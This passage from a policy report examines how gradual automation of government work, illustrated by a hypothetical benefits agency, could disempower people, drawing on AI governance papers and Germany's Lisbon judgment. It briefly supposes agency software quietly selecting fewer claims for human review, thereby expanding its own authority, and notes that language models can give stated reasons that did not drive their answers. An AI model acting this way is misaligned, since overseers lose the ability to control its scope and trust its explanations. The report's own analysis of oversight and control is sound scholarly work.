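The loss of skilled staff may be the hardest of these changes to reverse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions come to see human deliberation as a cost and delegate more, so people lose the ability to do the work and contesting decisions eventually becomes "impossible". The paper gives no measurements, and any of these steps might not follow from the one before. Michigan's agency put staff back into its automated fraud cases in 2015, two years after the system started, when it presumably still had people who knew the work. An agency that waited ten years would find this harder, but "impossible" seems too strong because people can learn the job.

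### Reasons to expect correction

Each step gives somebody a new chance to refuse, which is an advantage over a single vote to automate everything. If each of the six steps independently had an 80% chance of approval, the agency would complete all of them about 26% of the time.

Much of the advantage disappears if the agency can try again. With three attempts at each step, it would complete all six about 95% of the time. This simplified calculation assumes that the agency can ask again at the next budget after a refusal, and that approvals are never reversed. Real institutions do reverse approvals, and the two sides disagree largely about how often.

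Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios seriously underestimate opposition to AI. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that slows them down, so the society they describe slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects AI to provoke organised resistance, political conflict and sudden reversals. Automation in benefits offices has provoked all of these on a small scale. Claimants in Idaho stopped the cuts to their care budgets, Australians forced the government to abandon Robodebt, and the court in Arkansas barred the state's algorithm for several months. Still, most of these people acted because the software had taken something from them. A system that paid claims promptly while slowly making its agency dependent on it would give few people a reason to sue or protest. Jedlička himself counts "lock-in", the difficulty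 of leaving an established path, among the mechanisms that will shape AI's future.

Courts also need time to act. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter warn that software may complete an unlawful action before a judge can forbid it, leaving people to seek compensation afterwards. They add that officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders or tell the press about abuses, and that AI systems will by default do neither.

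Authority is sometimes easier to revoke than the voting figures suggest. Houston's school district let its contract for teacher scores lapse. The Supreme Court ended the emergency tariffs by interpreting the statute, so Congress did not need 67 senators. Officials also don't always carry out the automation they announce. Notice & Comment describes a 2025 proposal by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026 and save 93% of the working hours involved. In autumn 2025, the expected flood of regulatory actions had not appeared. At the Transportation Department, however, ProPublica reported that the general counsel told staff in an internal meeting that "we're flooding the zone" with new rules.

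Some delegation is also worth keeping. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions. He adds that people can often correct an algorithm once they find a fault, but may not be able to correct a human decision-maker. If adjudicators in the example wrongly decided 8% of claims and the software only 2%, returning to manual decisions would cause 5,400 more errors a year. A claimant who waited six weeks for an adjudicator in 2020 might not regard the older system as more accountable.

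*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it serves the interests of the people it works for. Such a system might even increase people's effective control by telling them truthfully where their policies lead. The reply also argues that slow problems are easier to deal with than sudden ones, because people can watch them develop and use AI to help solve them.

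This argument is persuasive where someone is watching and can act alone, but weaker where several institutions compete. Suppose every state knows that keeping experienced adjudicators is wise, but each is under pressure to have the lowest administrative costs. An honest AI adviser could explain the problem to all 50 governors, and each might still cut staff because the others were doing it. People disagree about whether better advice helps governments cooperate or mainly helps them compete.

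The same reply's most important objection is that people in formal positions of power would keep it. If AI is not misaligned, the author sees a danger that power will be concentrated in a small group, but finds it hard to see how that group would also lose control. The benefits agency fits this description quite well. In year one, 120 adjudicators each used some judgement about what counted as a good reason to quit. In year ten, the director can change the result in thousands of cases by changing one instruction. The adjudicators and claimants have lost influence, while the director, or a governor who gives the director orders, may have gained some. But the director's control over the outcome depends on understanding what the software does with that instruction.

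### The Lisbon judgment on powers a parliament must keep

Courts can consider the combined effect of successive transfers of power. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did so as member states gave more and more powers to the European Union. Its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) concerned the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the EU new powers and let governments take more decisions without unanimity. Members of parliament and private citizens argued that so much power had moved to the EU that voting in German elections was losing its meaning.

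The court allowed Germany to join the treaty, but on conditions. Every transfer of power must be limited in scope and, in principle, revocable. Parliament may not issue "blanket authorisations". The EU may not acquire the power to decide its own powers (*Kompetenz-Kompetenz* in German law). The judges foresaw that the EU could acquire this power gradually, since institutions tend to interpret vague powers broadly and build on those they already have. Grimm's commentary on the judgment, *Defending Sovereign Statehood against Transforming the European Union into a State*, discusses the "creeping evisceration of state legislative authority".

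The court also identified fields in which national institutions must keep substantial room to decide: criminal law, the use of force by the police and army, the main decisions on taxes and spending, social policy, and culturally important matters such as family law, schools and religion. Parliament must approve each deployment of German troops abroad, and German legislators must make all fundamental social policy decisions on their own authority. The judges compared the amount of power transferred with the democratic control over it, without setting a fixed amount that the state must retain. If the two no longer match, German institutions must try to change the arrangement and, in an extreme case, stop taking part.

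The court found that a law meant to protect parliament's role in later transfers was too weak, and it barred Germany from completing ratification until parliament strengthened that law. The treaty allowed some later changes to take effect without a new ratification. The court required German legislators to take part in those changes too, so that approving the treaty would not count as approving every later change.

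The judgment does not concern AI, and the comparison with software is this report's, not the court's. A court using the same reasoning would ask what the benefits agency had handed over in total and whether anyone could still take it back. The rule against *Kompetenz-Kompetenz* fits surprisingly well. From year seven, the agency's software decides most claims and can also select the ones that need an adjudicator. If it learns to select fewer, it has enlarged its own authority without any official approving the change. A court following the German approach could require a person to set the rules for which claims need an adjudicator and approve every change to them.

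The analogy also suggests who could sue. The German complainants relied on their right to vote, so they could sue before an EU decision harmed them personally. American plaintiffs generally have to show an injury of their own. A claimant whose benefits arrived on time would have no such injury, even if nobody at her agency could explain the rules anymore.

However, the German court was protecting a part of the constitution that even an amendment can't remove, and most countries have no protection that strong. The EU is also a separate organisation with its own institutions, while an agency's software legally remains a tool of the agency. Finally, a treaty records what a state has given away, whereas gradual automation leaves only scattered contracts, budgets and update notes. A court would need better records before it could make a similar comparison.

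### Rules for AI delegates, and who controls them

Caputo proposes borrowing from five parts of US administrative law for the governance of AI itself, such as how a developer decides when a model is risky enough to need thorough testing. He would give an AI system a specific purpose, require it to state its reasons and consider the whole record, and let the public contribute. People might reserve some decisions for themselves, including those on the most important risk thresholds and the military's use of autonomous AI. He calls the analysis preliminary.

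Most of this would transfer easily to a benefits agency, but one of Caputo's examples would miss gradual change. When AI allocates the staff who test a developer's systems for dangers, he suggests human approval for "huge shifts". Suppose a benefits agency similarly required approval whenever the share of claims decided by software alone rose by more than ten percentage points. If the share rose by three points every quarter, comparing it with the previous quarter's share would never trigger the rule, but comparing it with the share that officials last approved would trigger it in the fourth quarter, when the total rise reached 12 points. Legislators could make the same correction to the food assistance rule without writing a new law on AI.

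Caputo's requirement to give reasons is harder to satisfy. Courts expect agencies to give the actual reasons for a decision, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation that had no effect on its answer. Caputo hopes that researchers will learn to inspect models well enough to check whether the stated reasons are the actual ones, perhaps better than anyone can check a human official's.

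Rozenshtein (2025), in the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, is more concerned about who controls the software. The Minnesota law professor describes five ways AI could strengthen the US presidency: more frequent emergencies, near-total enforcement of the law, mass persuasion, secret national security systems, and direct control of the bureaucracy. The last resembles what happened in the benefits agency. A president can't supervise nearly three million employees, so officials have always had some independence in practice. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts that checks every government memo against the president's preferences. AI would then shift authority from many officials to the president. DiNapoli (2026), in a response to the lecture, considers how such a model might also affect the government's records.

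Rozenshtein's point about enforcement shows how a statute's effect can change while its text stays the same. Congress set some severe penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore minor violations. Software that detects every violation makes those laws much harsher than Congress intended. Michigan's penalty of four times the disputed amount may have seemed reasonable when an investigator had to build each case.

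Rozenshtein suggests, among other remedies, that Congress authorise powerful AI systems before the executive uses them, and that declarations of emergency lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. He acknowledges that a president could veto such laws, interpret them narrowly or keep systems secret, and that a required human reviewer might approve decisions without scrutinising them. His view that courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies looks a little too pessimistic since the tariff ruling, which rejected one of his examples of emergency power.

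O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should have to approve individual systems for certain functions by default. The number of government AI uses makes this difficult. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that the government's inventory for April 2026 listed 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 were deployed or in pilot. A committee that spent an hour discussing each of those 1,818 would need 227 eight-hour days. Prior approval could therefore work only for a small group of powerful systems, and it would need a rule like the Pentagon's that requires a new review after major changes. Some bills take narrower approaches, and Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype* (2026) surveys pending legislation on AI in rulemaking.

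### Expiry dates and reserved decisions

An expiry date reverses the problem Diedrich describes. If a law let an agency automate determinations for five years, the permission would end unless Congress renewed it, and the President could not preserve it with a veto. Supporters would have to win a majority again and defend how the automation had performed over those five years.

Renewal can become routine, however. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force. Legislators are also unlikely to let a permission expire if the agency has nobody left to do the work, because that would stop people's benefits.

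The agency could avoid that trap by continuing to decide a random 5% of claims by hand. In the example, that is 4,500 claims a year, or full-time work for six adjudicators at the original pace. They could not immediately replace the software, but they could train others to do the work, and their decisions would give the agency an independent estimate of the software's error rate. The cost is easy to calculate in advance, so it would probably be among the first items cut when budgets are tight. A statute would therefore have to make the manual sample a condition of permission to automate.

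A list of decisions that only people may make would be simpler to understand and harder to erode in stages. Examples include the Senate committee's ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons and California's rule that a health professional must decide questions of medical necessity. The German court's list of essential fields would be a reasonable place to look for more, but it is far too broad to copy. Parliament must control taxation, for example, but a human official doesn't need to calculate every tax bill.

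It makes more sense to reserve for people the choices that govern many other decisions. In a benefits agency, those would include what counts as a good reason to quit, what the penalties for fraud are, and which claims software may decide and which go to a person. The agency could still automate most individual claims, including those that software decides more accurately than its staff.

The list would also need to specify what the person must do. A director who signs the model's new definition after a ten-minute review has formally made the decision. A stricter rule could require the director to publish at least one serious alternative, explain why the agency rejected it, and name the experienced staff who examined both. An agency without such staff could not adopt the regulation until it hired some.
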